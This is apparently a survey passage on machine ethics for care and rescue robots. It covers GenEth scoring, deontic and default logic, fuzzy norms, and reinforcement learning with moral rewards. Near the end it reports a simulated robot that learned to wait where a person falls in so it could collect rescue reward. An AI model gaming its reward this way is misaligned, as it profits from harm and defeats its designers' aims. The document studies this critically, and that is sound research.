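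In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson apply a later program, GenEth, to medication reminders. A patient has refused a dose, and the robot must decide whether to notify an overseer, such as a nurse. Each option gets a score for how far it satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) each duty. Scores range from −1 to 1 for preventing harm, −2 to 2 for doing good, and −1 to 1 for respecting autonomy.

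The program subtracts the scores for not notifying from the scores for notifying. Call the differences *h* for harm, *b* for benefit and *a* for autonomy. A case is positive if the ethicists preferred to notify, and negative if they preferred not to. The program searches for minimum values of *h*, *b* and *a* that the positive cases meet and the negative ones do not. It starts with minimums so low that every case passes, then raises them only enough to exclude the negative cases. If one set of minimums does not cover all the positive cases, the program adds another set as an alternative. This is a form of inductive logic programming, which infers logical rules from examples.

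GenEth's principle is to notify if at least one of these conditions holds:

- *h* is at least 1.
- *b* is at least 3.
- *h* is at least −1, *b* is at least −3 and *a* is at least −1.

The table applies it to four versions of Mrs M.'s refusal, with scores chosen here for illustration. Each triple gives harm, benefit and autonomy in that order.

| Case | Notify | Don't notify | Difference | Verdict |
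|---|---|---|---|---|
| The medicine makes her a little more comfortable | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 2, −2) | Don't notify |
| The medicine helps her a lot | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 3, −2) | Notify |
| She will be in pain without it | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −2) | Notify |
| She has a fever and refuses everything | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | Notify |

In the first case, *h* is below 1, *b* is below 3, and *a* is below the −1 that the last condition requires, so the robot respects the refusal. In the second case, raising one score by a single point brings *b* to 3, which reverses the verdict. The fever also reverses it, but only if somebody detects the fever and changes the scores. Because her mind is not clear, notifying no longer violates her autonomy, so the last condition holds.

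Scores can also change over time. The Andersons imagine a care-home robot that lets a resident put off a medicine while he is chatting. When he ignores a second reminder, and a doctor has said he will soon be in a lot of pain without the dose, the robot goes to find a nurse. A prototype ran on a Nao robot. UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* (2010) reports that the robot uses its learned principle to work out how often to remind people and when to notify someone.

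The last condition can lead the robot to choose an action that is worse on every duty. Suppose the medicine has turned out to be slightly harmful and the overseer would press Mrs M. to take it anyway. Notifying might then be worse by one point on all three duties, a difference of (−1, −1, −1). All three numbers meet the minimums, so under the principle the robot should notify. Presumably no training case looked like this, so nothing led the program to raise its minimums. Anderson and Anderson describe verdicts on untested cases as provisional, and an ethicist who thought of this case could correct the verdict by adding it to the training cases.

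These scores don't represent probability separately. Harm has only three values, so a certain headache and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a stroke might both get −1. Whoever enters the score has to combine how bad an outcome is with how likely it is before the principle is applied. The method therefore depends on prediction too, but a doctor makes the forecast instead of a simulator.

### Whose verdicts?

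The Andersons want machines to act only where ethicists agree. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) are optimistic about finding agreement because they think we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. But Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension, so keeping the machine out of disputed cases does not avoid the moral choice. The Andersons also test their principles by comparing the machine's answers with an ethicist's on the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of them match. Passing shows that the program learned what the ethicists taught it, but does not show that they were right.

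In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, presented at the 2018 AI, Ethics, and Society conference (AIES), Hooker and Kim argued that ethicists' intuitions are a poor foundation even when they agree. Irrelevant features of a situation can sway moral intuitions, and Hooker and Kim say that professionals' intuitions don't differ significantly from anyone else's. Their evidence for the second point is indirect because, as they acknowledge, the review they cite examined whether ethicists behave consistently with their beliefs, not their intuitions about cases.

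Hooker and Kim would derive the robot's rules from the requirement that an agent's reasons be consistent, which is a deontological approach in the tradition of Kant. They treat every action as part of a plan of the form "if these reasons hold, do this". The agent whose plans matter is the programmer, since they do not regard the machine as autonomous in the full sense. A plan has to pass three tests:

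- Generalisation: the agent can rationally believe that the plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons acted on it.
- Autonomy: the plan does not interfere with other people's plans.
- Utility: the agent can rationally believe that no other available plan that passes the first two tests would do more good.

The autonomy test checks whether an action interferes with a person's plan. Suppose you plan to cross the road if no cars are coming. Someone who pulls you back from an empty road interferes with that plan, but someone who pulls you out of the path of a car you have not noticed does not, because you never planned to cross in front of a car.

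Hooker and Kim then take the first case in the table, in which the medicine only makes the patient more comfortable. The Andersons, following a book on medical ethics, count notifying the overseer as a violation of autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree because, although the patient may not want the overseer to know, that is a preference and not a plan, and notifying does not stop the patient from doing anything. They assume that notifying passes the generalisation test and does more good, so they conclude that the robot should notify the overseer. The Andersons conclude that it should not.

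They next suppose that a patient whom the robot reports will lose some privileges, such as outings. Reporting can then interfere with the patient's plan to go out. The robot may still report a patient who gave informed consent to this arrangement on moving in, because any rational plan to go out will then be conditional on having taken the medicine. Without that consent, reporting is wrong. For the consent to be real, staff must explain the consequences and the patient must have realistic alternatives to agreeing.

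This has an advantage over scoring, because autonomy becomes a limit that no benefit can outweigh. But the definition of autonomy is too narrow for nursing. Under English guidance for care homes, staff report a resident's continuing refusal to the prescriber if the resident agrees. On Hooker and Kim's account, the resident's agreement matters only if the report will lead to some restriction. Someone who thinks patients should have a say in who hears about their refusals will reject the definition, probably because of an intuition about cases like this one.

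### Do harm and autonomy share a scale?

Hooker and Kim also object to giving autonomy a score at all. They imagine a company that raises its share price by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain 1 point of benefit, a system that adds up scores must count the violation of the manager's autonomy as −10,001 to rule this out, but if there is only one shareholder, −2 is enough. The wrong done to the manager should not depend so heavily on how many people own shares.

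The objection is decisive against adding, but GenEth's reminder principle does not add. If it did, the first case in the table would be a tie, since both options total 0. Its benefit score also stops at 2, however many people gain. But the problem returns in another form, because a benefit difference of 3 satisfies the principle regardless of what happens to autonomy. That may be acceptable when the worst outcome is an unwelcome call to a nurse. However, a principle of the same form would favor sending the manager to prison if the shareholders' gain were scored highly enough.

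Designers can rank the considerations rather than decide how much of one outweighs another. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with an ordered list of principles, such as doing no harm and not damaging property, which picks the least unethical action according to that order. Dennis and colleagues' consequence engine similarly ranks people above robots. It selects the actions that are best for humans, then uses the outcome for the robot only to choose among them.

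Strictly ranking harm prevention and autonomy is too rigid for Lena. If preventing harm comes first, any risk of a headache justifies overriding Mrs M, but if autonomy comes first, Lena may not call a nurse against Mrs M's wishes even when Mrs M's life is in danger. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their engine, which cannot allow a robot to come slightly too close to a person to escape its own destruction.

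Vanderelst and Winfield combine a ranking with a cut-off. Their Nao robot scores a person's safety between 0 and 1 according to how far the person will end up from the dangerous spot. At 0.75 or below, that score alone determines how desirable an action is. Above 0.75, the robot ignores the score and considers only its own safety and any orders. With the numbers they used, the cut-off falls about 36 centimetres from the danger, so a difference of two centimetres can decide whether the person's safety overrides everything else or is ignored. They chose the shape of the scoring curve arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results, which is believable in an arena with only two destinations. The choice could matter more in a kitchen, where people often stand about 36 centimetres from hot pans.

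### Letting users set the numbers

Some recent systems let the people affected set the weights. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) builds on RobEthiChor, a 2025 system in which two robots negotiate for their users over a shared resource such as a lift. In the 2026 version, a single robot negotiates internally between two people who both want its help.

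Each user rates considerations from 1 to 5 in advance. In one example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a toilet, when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the way to the pharmacy. Bob rates small children 5, old age 4 and urgency 3. Alice rates them 4, 2 and 3. The robot first uses Alice's ratings and rejects Bob's request, because his age scores 2 and her child and urgency score 4 + 3 = 7. It then uses Bob's ratings to compare Alice's child with Bob's age. The child scores 5 and his age scores 4, so the robot stays with Alice. If neither user's ratings support the other's claim, the robot applies a default, such as first come, first served.

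This deals with who sets the numbers, and nobody has to compare Alice's points with Bob's. The problem of a common scale remains within each profile, because the robot adds up ranks as if they were amounts. Alice gives health conditions 5, her highest rank, and gives urgency and anxiety in crowds 3 each. Under her profile, someone who is in a hurry and anxious in crowds (6) therefore goes ahead of someone who is ill (5), although Alice might not agree with that order.

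Reichert and colleagues simulated 90 negotiations among ten fictional users, and all 90 ended as expected. The team had worked out the expected results from the same user profiles, so the simulation confirms that the program follows its rule but does not show whether real users would accept the results. The team leaves to future work a probabilistic treatment of claims that the robot cannot verify. The robot also does not predict how waiting would affect either person. It treats urgency as a yes-or-no condition, so Bob's pharmacy closing in two minutes would count the same as it closing in twenty.

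## How can a robot reason with moral norms that conflict?

If a robot decides by adding up scores, nobody can be sure what it will do without knowing the scores. Many people would rather know in advance that it will never do certain things. Designers can try to guarantee this with explicit norms, rules that require or forbid an action in stated circumstances.

In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) defend explicit norms with the example of a hospital robot. A patient needs resuscitating, and the robot has enough charge to do this but not to get back to its charging station afterwards. Other patients will probably need resuscitating later. Suppose that two others each have an 80% chance of needing it. Staying saves one life and leaving to recharge saves 1.6 on average, so a robot that maximises the expected number of lives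 saved will leave the first patient and recharge.

Baum, Hermanns and Speith think at least some ethicists would agree that the robot ought to stay with a patient who needs resuscitating. Those who disagree would still have a reason not to build a robot that leaves, because people who saw it go would stop trusting it. A designer could include the loss of trust in the calculation as another harm, and Baum et al. accept that this might be enough for a full moral agent. But robots are not full moral agents, and people want guarantees before one enters the ward. A calculation cannot provide them, because a different forecast can reverse its result, whereas a rule against leaving such a patient does not depend on a forecast about other patients.

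But the hospital may also want a rule that the robot always keeps enough charge to reach the station. The robot cannot obey both rules in this case, so it needs a way to reason about conflicting norms.

### Standard deontic logic

Logicians usually start from standard deontic logic, which developed out of work by Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. It adds a symbol O to ordinary logic, so that O*p* means that *p* is obligatory. With ¬ for "not", P*p* (*p* is permissible) is short for ¬O¬*p*, and F*p* (*p* is forbidden) is short for O¬*p*. Three principles govern O:

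- If O(*p* → *q*) and O*p*, then O*q*.
- If O*p*, then ¬O¬*p*.
- If *p* is a theorem of the logic, so is O*p*.

The second excludes conflicting obligations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians generally treat the last as a technical convenience. Logicians interpret the formulas using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. At least one world is always acceptable, and an action is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world.

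If Lena must give every prescribed dose and never medicate a person who refuses, then when Mrs M. refuses her tablet, Lena is obliged both to give it (O*g*) and not to give it (O¬*g*). By the second principle, O*g* implies ¬O¬*g*, which contradicts O¬*g*. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program could then prove that Lena ought to crush the tablet into the yoghurt.

Dropping the second principle does not solve the problem. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, discuss two weaker principles that seem hard to give up. One is that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it entails. For example, if you ought to drive no faster than 50 miles an hour, you ought to drive no faster than 100. The other is that if you ought to do each of two compatible things, you ought to do both. Here is what they imply for Lena:

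1. Lena ought to give the tablet.
2. Lena ought not to give the tablet.
3. Giving the tablet entails giving it or locking Mrs M. out of the house. So, from 1, Lena ought to give the tablet or lock her out.
4. Lena could comply with both 2 and 3 by locking her out, so they are compatible. Lena therefore ought to give the tablet or lock her out, and also not give the tablet.
5. That entails locking her out, so Lena ought to lock her out.

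In Nair and Horty's version, someone who both ought and ought not to meet Sam for a drink ends up with an obligation to throw Sam into a canal. Some philosophers conclude that genuine obligations never conflict. Even if they are right, this does not help designers much, because the rules people give a robot can still conflict.

### Obligations that follow a failure

Standard deontic logic also has trouble with what a robot should do after it has broken a norm. van der Torre and Tan define contrary-to-duty obligations as those that are in force only if another obligation has been violated. Robots need them because they often fail. Suppose Lena's wheel catches on a rug, and the following are all true:

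1. Lena ought to offer the tablet at eight.
2. It ought to be that if Lena offers the tablet at eight, it does not send the nurse a missed-dose alert.
3. If Lena does not offer the tablet at eight, it ought to send the alert.
4. Lena does not offer the tablet at eight.

This has the same structure as a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. The list leads to a contradiction, even though nothing seems wrong with it. By the first principle of the logic, 1 and 2 imply that Lena ought not to send the alert, while 3 and 4 imply that it ought to.

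One could rewrite 3 to match 2, as "it ought to be that if Lena does not offer the tablet, it sends the alert". This removes the contradiction, but the new sentence already follows from 1, as does "it ought to be that if Lena does not offer the tablet, it plays the trumpet". One could instead rewrite 2 to match 3, as "if Lena offers the tablet, it ought not to send the alert". But that follows from 4 alone, because in this logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes the same difficulty in many similar systems, in which the sentences either contradict one another or are not independent, though intuitively they should be.

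Lena offers the tablet at eight in every acceptable possible world, so we can't use those worlds to work out what Lena should do if it is still stuck on the rug at nine.

### Horty's default theory

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, treats norms as default rules, which hold unless something defeats them. Default rules come from work by Raymond Reiter in 1980. As *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) explains, applying such rules in different orders can produce contradictory conclusions, so some systems rank them. A default theory of Horty's kind has three parts:

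- W is a set of background facts.
- D is a set of default rules of the form "if X, then Y".
- < is a priority order, in which δ < δ′ means that rule δ′ is stronger than rule δ. It can leave some pairs of rules unranked.

In Horty's *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, a reason is the "if" part of a rule that applies. The task is to find out which rules the robot should act on. Any subset of the rules is a scenario, and each scenario is a candidate answer. Relative to a given scenario, a rule is:

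- triggered if its "if" part follows from the facts and the scenario's conclusions;
- conflicted if the facts and the scenario's conclusions imply that its own conclusion is false;
- defeated if a stronger triggered rule has a conclusion that, given the facts, implies that its own conclusion is false;
- binding if it is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it. Horty requires a proper scenario to be stable and its rules to rest ultimately on the facts. Without the second requirement, the rule "if A, then A" could support itself, because its conclusion would trigger it. The robot's obligations follow from the facts together with the conclusions of a proper scenario.

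In the case of the missed tablet, Lena has three rules: offer the tablet at eight, don't send the alert if it offers the tablet, and send the alert if it doesn't. Lena did not offer the tablet, so the first rule is conflicted, the second is not triggered, and the third is binding, and Lena sends the alert. This result depends on reading "if it offers the tablet" as a condition about what happened. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) distinguishes such factual conditions from deontic ones, which concern what ought to happen.

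But the theory no longer implies that Lena ought to have offered the tablet. It treats a broken rule the same way as a rule that did not apply, although an inspector would want to know the difference. A designer who uses default rules would need to record violations separately.

### A person on the bridge

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, apply Horty's theory to a robot that delivers parcels in a simple grid world. A narrow bridge connects two shores. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out in time. If the robot moves onto an occupied square of the bridge, it pushes the person there into the water. In the hard case, one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the robot's path to the first.

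The robot has two rules, Wait, which requires it to wait if someone is on the bridge, and Rescue, which requires it to rescue anyone who is drowning. Baum and colleagues want robots to learn such rules from feedback, but this example assumes the robot already has them. Someone is on the bridge, someone is drowning, and the robot cannot both wait and rescue. The program establishes the last fact by checking whether any single next move would count towards both. If the drowning person were within reach of the shore, the robot could wait and pull them out, so it would have to follow both rules.

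There are four scenarios. The table gives the binding rules for each, first with Rescue ranked above Wait and then with no ranking.

| Scenario | Binding if Rescue ranks higher | Binding with no ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | Rescue | Wait, Rescue |
| Wait | None | Wait |
| Rescue | Rescue | Rescue |
| Wait, Rescue | None | None |

The facts trigger both rules in every row. In the second row, the scenario concludes that the robot waits. This rules out a rescue, so Rescue is conflicted. With the ranking, Wait is also defeated, because Rescue is stronger and rules out waiting. Neither rule then binds, so the scenario does not match its binding rules and is not proper. In the last row, both rules are conflicted because the two conclusions contradict the facts.

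With the ranking, only the third row matches, so the robot ought to rescue the drowning person, even though it has to push the other person into the water. Without the ranking, the second and third rows both match, so there are two proper scenarios. Baum and colleagues call any scenario that matches in this way proper, leaving out Horty's further requirement. The omission makes no difference here, because the "if" parts of their rules are facts about people and the conclusions are actions, so no rule can trigger itself.

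### When nothing breaks the tie

Horty gives two accounts of what an agent ought to do when there is more than one proper scenario. On the conflict account, it ought to do whatever follows from at least one of them, so the robot ought to wait and ought to rescue, although it cannot do both. On the disjunctive account, it ought to do only what follows from all of them. "Wait or rescue" follows from all of them, but neither act does on its own, so the robot may do either.

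Baum and colleagues swap these names in their definition, and so does a later work on the same approach, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), apparently by mistake. Horty points out that accepting an "ought" from any one scenario can yield both O*p* and O¬*p*, which is a conflict, whereas requiring all scenarios to agree cannot. Baum and colleagues' robot still follows the disjunctive account in Horty's sense, because it picks one proper scenario at random and obeys all its rules.

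Horty calls an arbitrary choice of this kind sensible. But in the algorithm of Baum and colleagues, the robot chooses again at every step. Suppose it is right in front of someone who stays where they are on the bridge, and each choice is a fair coin toss. If it waits, it can still push at the next step, but it cannot undo a push. The chance that it is still waiting after five steps is 1 in 32. A robot with no ranking therefore acts much like one that ranks Rescue first. Tossing one coin and keeping to the result would give the two people an equal chance.

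### Doing harm and allowing it

The logic would work just as well if Wait ranked above Rescue. The table would then have one proper scenario, containing only Wait, and the robot would let the first person drown. The moral judgement is in the ranking, which someone has to supply.

The ranking that Baum and colleagues use conflicts with a common view that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a rescuer who is driving to save five people from the tide and finds someone trapped on the road. Foot held that the rescuer may not drive over that person to reach the five. Under the ranking, the robot on the bridge pushes one person into the water to reach only one other.

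Baum and colleagues offer their ranking as an example and do not try to settle what is right, though they find it intuitive that a robot following it has good reasons for its decisions. The ranking is easiest to defend if the robot can pull out both people in time. Both then survive, though one has been knocked into the water. Even someone who thinks that doing harm is worse than allowing it could accept that, because the harm done is much smaller than the harm prevented. But the two rules do not distinguish this situation from one in which the robot has time to pull out only one person. Pushing past then replaces one drowning with another, and someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to prefer it.

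Some philosophers deny that the difference between doing and allowing matters in itself. James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead so they can inherit. One drowns the child in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, sees the child slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man seems just as bad as the first. But both men have terrible motives, which the robot on the bridge does not, and those motives might hide a difference that matters in other cases.

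A robot that shares footpaths with strangers should probably rank Wait higher unless there is a special reason to go ahead. Someone it pushed off the bridge would have a complaint that the drowning person lacks, because the robot did not put the drowning person in the water. A human bystander has to react in seconds, but a robot's designers decide beforehand what it will do, so if it waits and someone drowns, that is as much a result of their decision as a push would be. They might therefore choose whichever rule will save more lives overall. But a hospital also writes rules for its porters beforehand, and this does not entitle it to tell them to push visitors into a river whenever that would save more people.

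Horty extends the theory so that rules can have priorities as their conclusions, which lets it express such a policy. One rule would rank Wait above Rescue. A second, stronger rule would reverse that ranking if the robot can pull both people out in time. The designers would still have to decide how sure the robot must be that it can.

### Refusals that stop counting

A reason can be defeated by a stronger opposing reason, or by information that stops it from being a reason, which philosophers call undercutting. In Nair and Horty's example, Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird. If Rachael then tells you that Eric cannot distinguish birds from other things, you no longer have a reason to believe Eric, but you have not gained a reason to believe that Tweety is not a bird.

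Mrs M.'s fever works in the same way: it undercuts her refusal without being a reason for her to take the tablet. Horty represents undercutting with rules that switch off other rules. Lena could have three:

- Offer: if a dose is due, keep offering it.
- Withdraw, which is stronger than Offer: if Mrs M. refuses, put the tablet away.
- Exclude: if a fever has clouded her mind, Withdraw does not apply.

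Normally, a refusal triggers Withdraw, which defeats Offer. When the fever clouds her mind, Exclude stops anything from triggering Withdraw, and the only proper scenario contains Offer and Exclude. The Andersons' program reached a similar result only after someone had changed the autonomy scores. Here the rules include the reason the refusal no longer counts, although Lena still needs a way to detect that her mind is not clear.

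### Norms that apply by degrees

In Horty's theory, a fact either triggers a rule or does not, but a mind can be more or less clear. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Its example is a care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot should open them if the user is dressed. If the user is undressed, it should leave the curtains closed, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

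The user decides what counts as dressed by scoring types of clothing. In one example, a T-shirt scores 0.4, trousers 0.5 and a hat 0.1, and the total has to reach 0.8. Someone in a T-shirt and trousers scores 0.9 and counts as dressed, but someone in a T-shirt and a hat scores only 0.5 and does not.

For distress, the robot uses age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each rule links a combination of these, such as old age with high readings on all three measurements, to low, medium or high distress, which have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A rule's weight *w* is the degree to which the worst-fitting of the four inputs fits it. The distress score is the weighted average of the rules' values *D*:

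D* = Σ(*D* × *w*) / Σ*w*

In Assadi and Inverardi's worked example, the distress score is 0.635. This is above their threshold of 0.6 for high distress, so the robot opens the curtains although the user is undressed. They justify the threshold by saying that high distress dominates above 0.6. But if only the medium and high rules apply, a score of 0.635 means that medium distress has 55% of the weight and high distress 45% (0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635). High distress has the larger share only above 0.65, and with that threshold the curtains would stay closed.

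The measurements are also a rough guide to distress. For a 40-year-old, a medium heart rate is 90 to 153 beats a minute, a commonly recommended range for exercise. Hard exercise might push someone's heart rate above that range, while fear might not if the person is lying in bed. Assadi and Inverardi have not tested the method on people. Even with accurate scores, the robot would know only whether someone is highly distressed. High distress takes priority over privacy because of the order of the clauses in the rule, so fuzzy logic leaves the ranking of norms to the designer.

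### What strict norms cost

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, measured what happens when a robot ranks its norms in different ways. They simulated a rescue vehicle on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with five victims and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 squares. A user assigns the vehicle one victim to rescue. It can carry two people, and must reach each victim within 45 units of time. They compared five agents on the same 1,000 random maps:

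- The amoral agent goes straight for the assigned victim, through hazards if necessary.
- The utilitarian agent also picks up other victims nearby if that raises its utility score.
- The deontic agent goes only for the assigned victim and avoids hazards.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent picks up others but avoids hazards.
- The dutiful agent does the same, but makes a detour only if it can still save the assigned victim, and makes at most one.

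In one version, entering a hazard square broke a norm but took no extra time. The dutiful agent then saved the assigned victim in 81.1% of runs, compared with 50.7% for the utilitarian-deontic agent. It also saved more people overall, with an average of 1.54 compared with 1.36.

The utility score helps to explain this, because the agent calculates it only up to the moment it picks up the extra victim. The score adds 50 points for each person on board and subtracts 100 for each death, but if the assigned victim dies later because of the detour, that death does not count. The comparison is therefore unfair to utilitarianism, since a utilitarian agent that looked further ahead would often refuse the same detours. The dutiful agent lacks foresight too, but keeping its commitment partly makes up for this.

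The norm against entering hazards more clearly reduced the number of rescues. The amoral agent saved the assigned victim in every run of this version, while the deontic agent did so in 81.1%. The hazard zones cover up to 80 of the 400 squares, so most of the victims the deontic agent failed to save were probably inside one. When entering a hazard square took five extra units of time, the deontic agent saved more assigned victims than the amoral agent (81.3% against 72.6%), because driving through hazards made the amoral agent late.

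Nobody in the simulation gets hurt when the vehicle enters a hazard zone. When hazards don't slow it down either, the norm protects no one, and the deontic agent fails to rescue nearly a fifth of the people it was sent to save. In a real fire, staying out could be the right decision if a rescued child were already on board.

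## How can a robot learn which reasons matter?

Designers who rank a robot's norms in advance have to foresee which ones will conflict. Some researchers would rather have the robot learn its moral priorities from experience or correction, and most of them start from reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The goal is to find the policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, that has the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 at the next step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third. A delivery robot that gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for anything else will therefore learn to take the quickest route, even if a person is standing in the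 way.

### Moral rewards

The obvious remedy is to reward the robot for good behaviour as well as for doing its task. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a growing trend of treating moral good and evil as additional goals that the user specifies.

Suppose a robot is four steps from its destination when a person blocks its way on a bridge, and it loses 0.4 for pushing someone off. Pushing the person off earns 0.9³ − 0.4, or about 0.33. If the person will move after seven steps, waiting earns 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the robot waits. If they will move after eight, waiting earns about 0.31, so the robot pushes. The switch at eight steps follows from the penalty, the discount and the distance, although nobody decided that a parcel should matter more than a person at that point.

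Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate score for each aim and usually combines the scores with weights. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Lisa Dargasz, describes how Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose the moral weight. They calculate the lowest weight at which the best policy always does as well as it can morally, however much worse it does at the task. In the example, a penalty above 0.73, the full value of the delivery, would be enough.

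This stops the robot from putting a parcel ahead of a person, but it can still push one person to rescue another, because penalties for pushing and rewards for rescuing go into the same moral total. Dargasz objects that such methods commit the robot to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. This objection is a little too strong, because a designer can penalize the act of pushing whatever its consequences. Some philosophers also think that any moral theory can be restated as a theory about outcomes, though others dispute this. Still, a robot that adds up rewards will push one person if doing so lets it rescue enough others. Someone who thinks that no number of rescues justifies a push would need an unlimited penalty.

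Baum and colleagues also object that a robot trained this way has no explicit justification for its actions, only an estimate that they will bring the most reward. Knoks and Slavkovik make the same complaint about agents trained on human feedback, whose decisions can be justified only by saying that "it maximized the reward". They note that most of us will be satisfied if someone serves a vegan lunch and explains only that it seemed right, but we expect more of an explanation from a machine.

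### Learning from a judge's corrections

Baum and colleagues let the robot learn its task from rewards but take its obligations from reasons. They use Horty's logic of default rules, and the robot starts with no rules at all. Each step goes as follows:

1. The environment attaches labels to the current state for the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is on the bridge" or "someone is drowning".
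2. The robot applies its reason theory, which consists of rules linking labels to types of action and a ranking of those rules. This yields its obligations.
3. A shield removes every move that does not conform with all of those obligations. Baum and colleagues assume that the robot already knows which moves count towards which type of action.
4. From the moves that are left, the robot picks the one that its learned policy rates best for the delivery.
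5. A moral judge, who can be a person or a program, checks the move. If it was wrong, the judge tells the robot what it should have done and which label was the reason. Otherwise the judge stays silent.
6. After a correction, the robot adds the judge's rule if it lacks it, and ranks it above every rule it has just acted on.

Suppose a new robot delivers its parcel while someone drowns. The judge returns the action "rescue" and the reason "someone is drowning", which gives the robot its Rescue rule. A similar correction after it has pushed somebody gives it the Wait rule. Later it meets the hard case, where the only move towards the drowning person is down, onto the occupied bridge, and Wait forbids it. Neither rule outranks the other, so the robot picks one at random.

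Suppose the robot picks Wait. The shield removes "down" and leaves five moves: left, right, up, standing still and pulling someone out of the water. The robot stands still, and the judge again returns "rescue" and "someone is drowning". The robot already has this rule, so it only adds a ranking that puts Rescue above Wait. From then on, it follows Rescue whenever the two conflict.

The random choice keeps the robot from freezing like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay. But it also means that the robot learns nothing when it does the right thing by luck. If it had picked Rescue, the judge would have stayed silent and the tie would have remained.

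A correction of this kind is quick to give and easy to inspect, and people already criticise one another by saying what someone should have done and why. But after a single correction about one person on a bridge, the robot resolves every later conflict between the two rules the same way.

Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research, but judges who disagree could do real damage under their algorithm. Suppose a second judge sees the corrected robot push someone aside and tells it that it should have waited. The robot now ranks Wait above Rescue while still ranking Rescue above Wait. If the program applies its definitions literally, each rule defeats the other whenever they conflict, so neither binds. The robot is then free to continue its delivery over the bridge. More corrections would not help, because a correction only ranks a rule above the rules the robot has just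 acted on, and here it has acted on none.

### The reasons there are and the reasons the robot has

Baum and colleagues call an action externally justified if the normative reasons there are, taken together, favour it, and internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it.

A robot that has learned Wait but not Rescue will stop at an occupied bridge while someone drowns on the other side. Its only reason favours waiting, so its action is internally justified, but it is not externally justified if the rescue should have come first. A robot that serves peanut sauce because nobody recorded an allergy lacks a fact, whereas this robot may well detect the drowning person but has no rule that treats the drowning as a reason.

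The shield guarantees only internal justification, which can be trivial, since a robot with no rules cannot break any. The judge's corrections are supposed to bring the robot's reasons into line with the reasons that actually exist. Whether following such rules amounts to acting for a reason is a separate question.

### Tests on simulated bridges

Dargasz built a version of this robot and tested it in small grid worlds. The main one is a seven-by-seven grid in which one person crosses the only bridge while another walks along the far shore and falls into the water at a fixed spot. A person in the water drowns after 15 steps, and the robot cannot observe how much time is left.

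The thesis changes the design by separating moral constraints, such as not pushing people, from moral goals, such as rescuing them. A shield still enforces the constraints, but when a goal is binding, a neural network trained for that goal takes control of the robot. Dargasz trained one network to deliver parcels and one to rescue people, for 3,000 episodes each, and a third to predict which moves would push someone off the bridge. A judge that ranked rescuing first then corrected the robot for 100 episodes. The judge was a hard-coded program, so the test does not show whether people can teach the robot.

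For comparison, Dargasz trained a second robot for 30,000 episodes with Rodriguez-Soto's method. The table gives the results of 1,000 test runs for each.

| | Reason-based robot | Multi-objective robot |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based robot detected a conflict between its obligations in exactly 44 runs, matching its 44 pushes, so it pushed people only when its ranking required it. But the multi-objective robot had learned that it could wait a step for the bridge to clear and still reach the person in the water, so the 44 pushes were probably unnecessary.

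The multi-objective robot had also learned where the person always falls in, so it went there and waited for the accident. The reason-based robot often finished its delivery first, which ended the run. This explains the difference in rescues. It also shows a drawback of moral rewards, because a run with an accident and a rescue scores higher than a run with no accident, so the robot gains from being there when someone falls in.

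Dargasz argues that the multi-objective robot had overfitted, meaning that it had learned to rely on details of its training world that would not hold elsewhere, such as people always falling in at the same place and drowning after the same number of steps. The reason-based robot avoids this because its judge sets the ranking without access to those details. This is a fair criticism of the multi-objective robot, but it does not show that robots trained on moral rewards must overfit. Dargasz accepts that varying the drowning times in training might prevent overfitting, but leaves that comparison to future work because Rodriguez-Soto's method cannot handle chance events.

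### When the odds change

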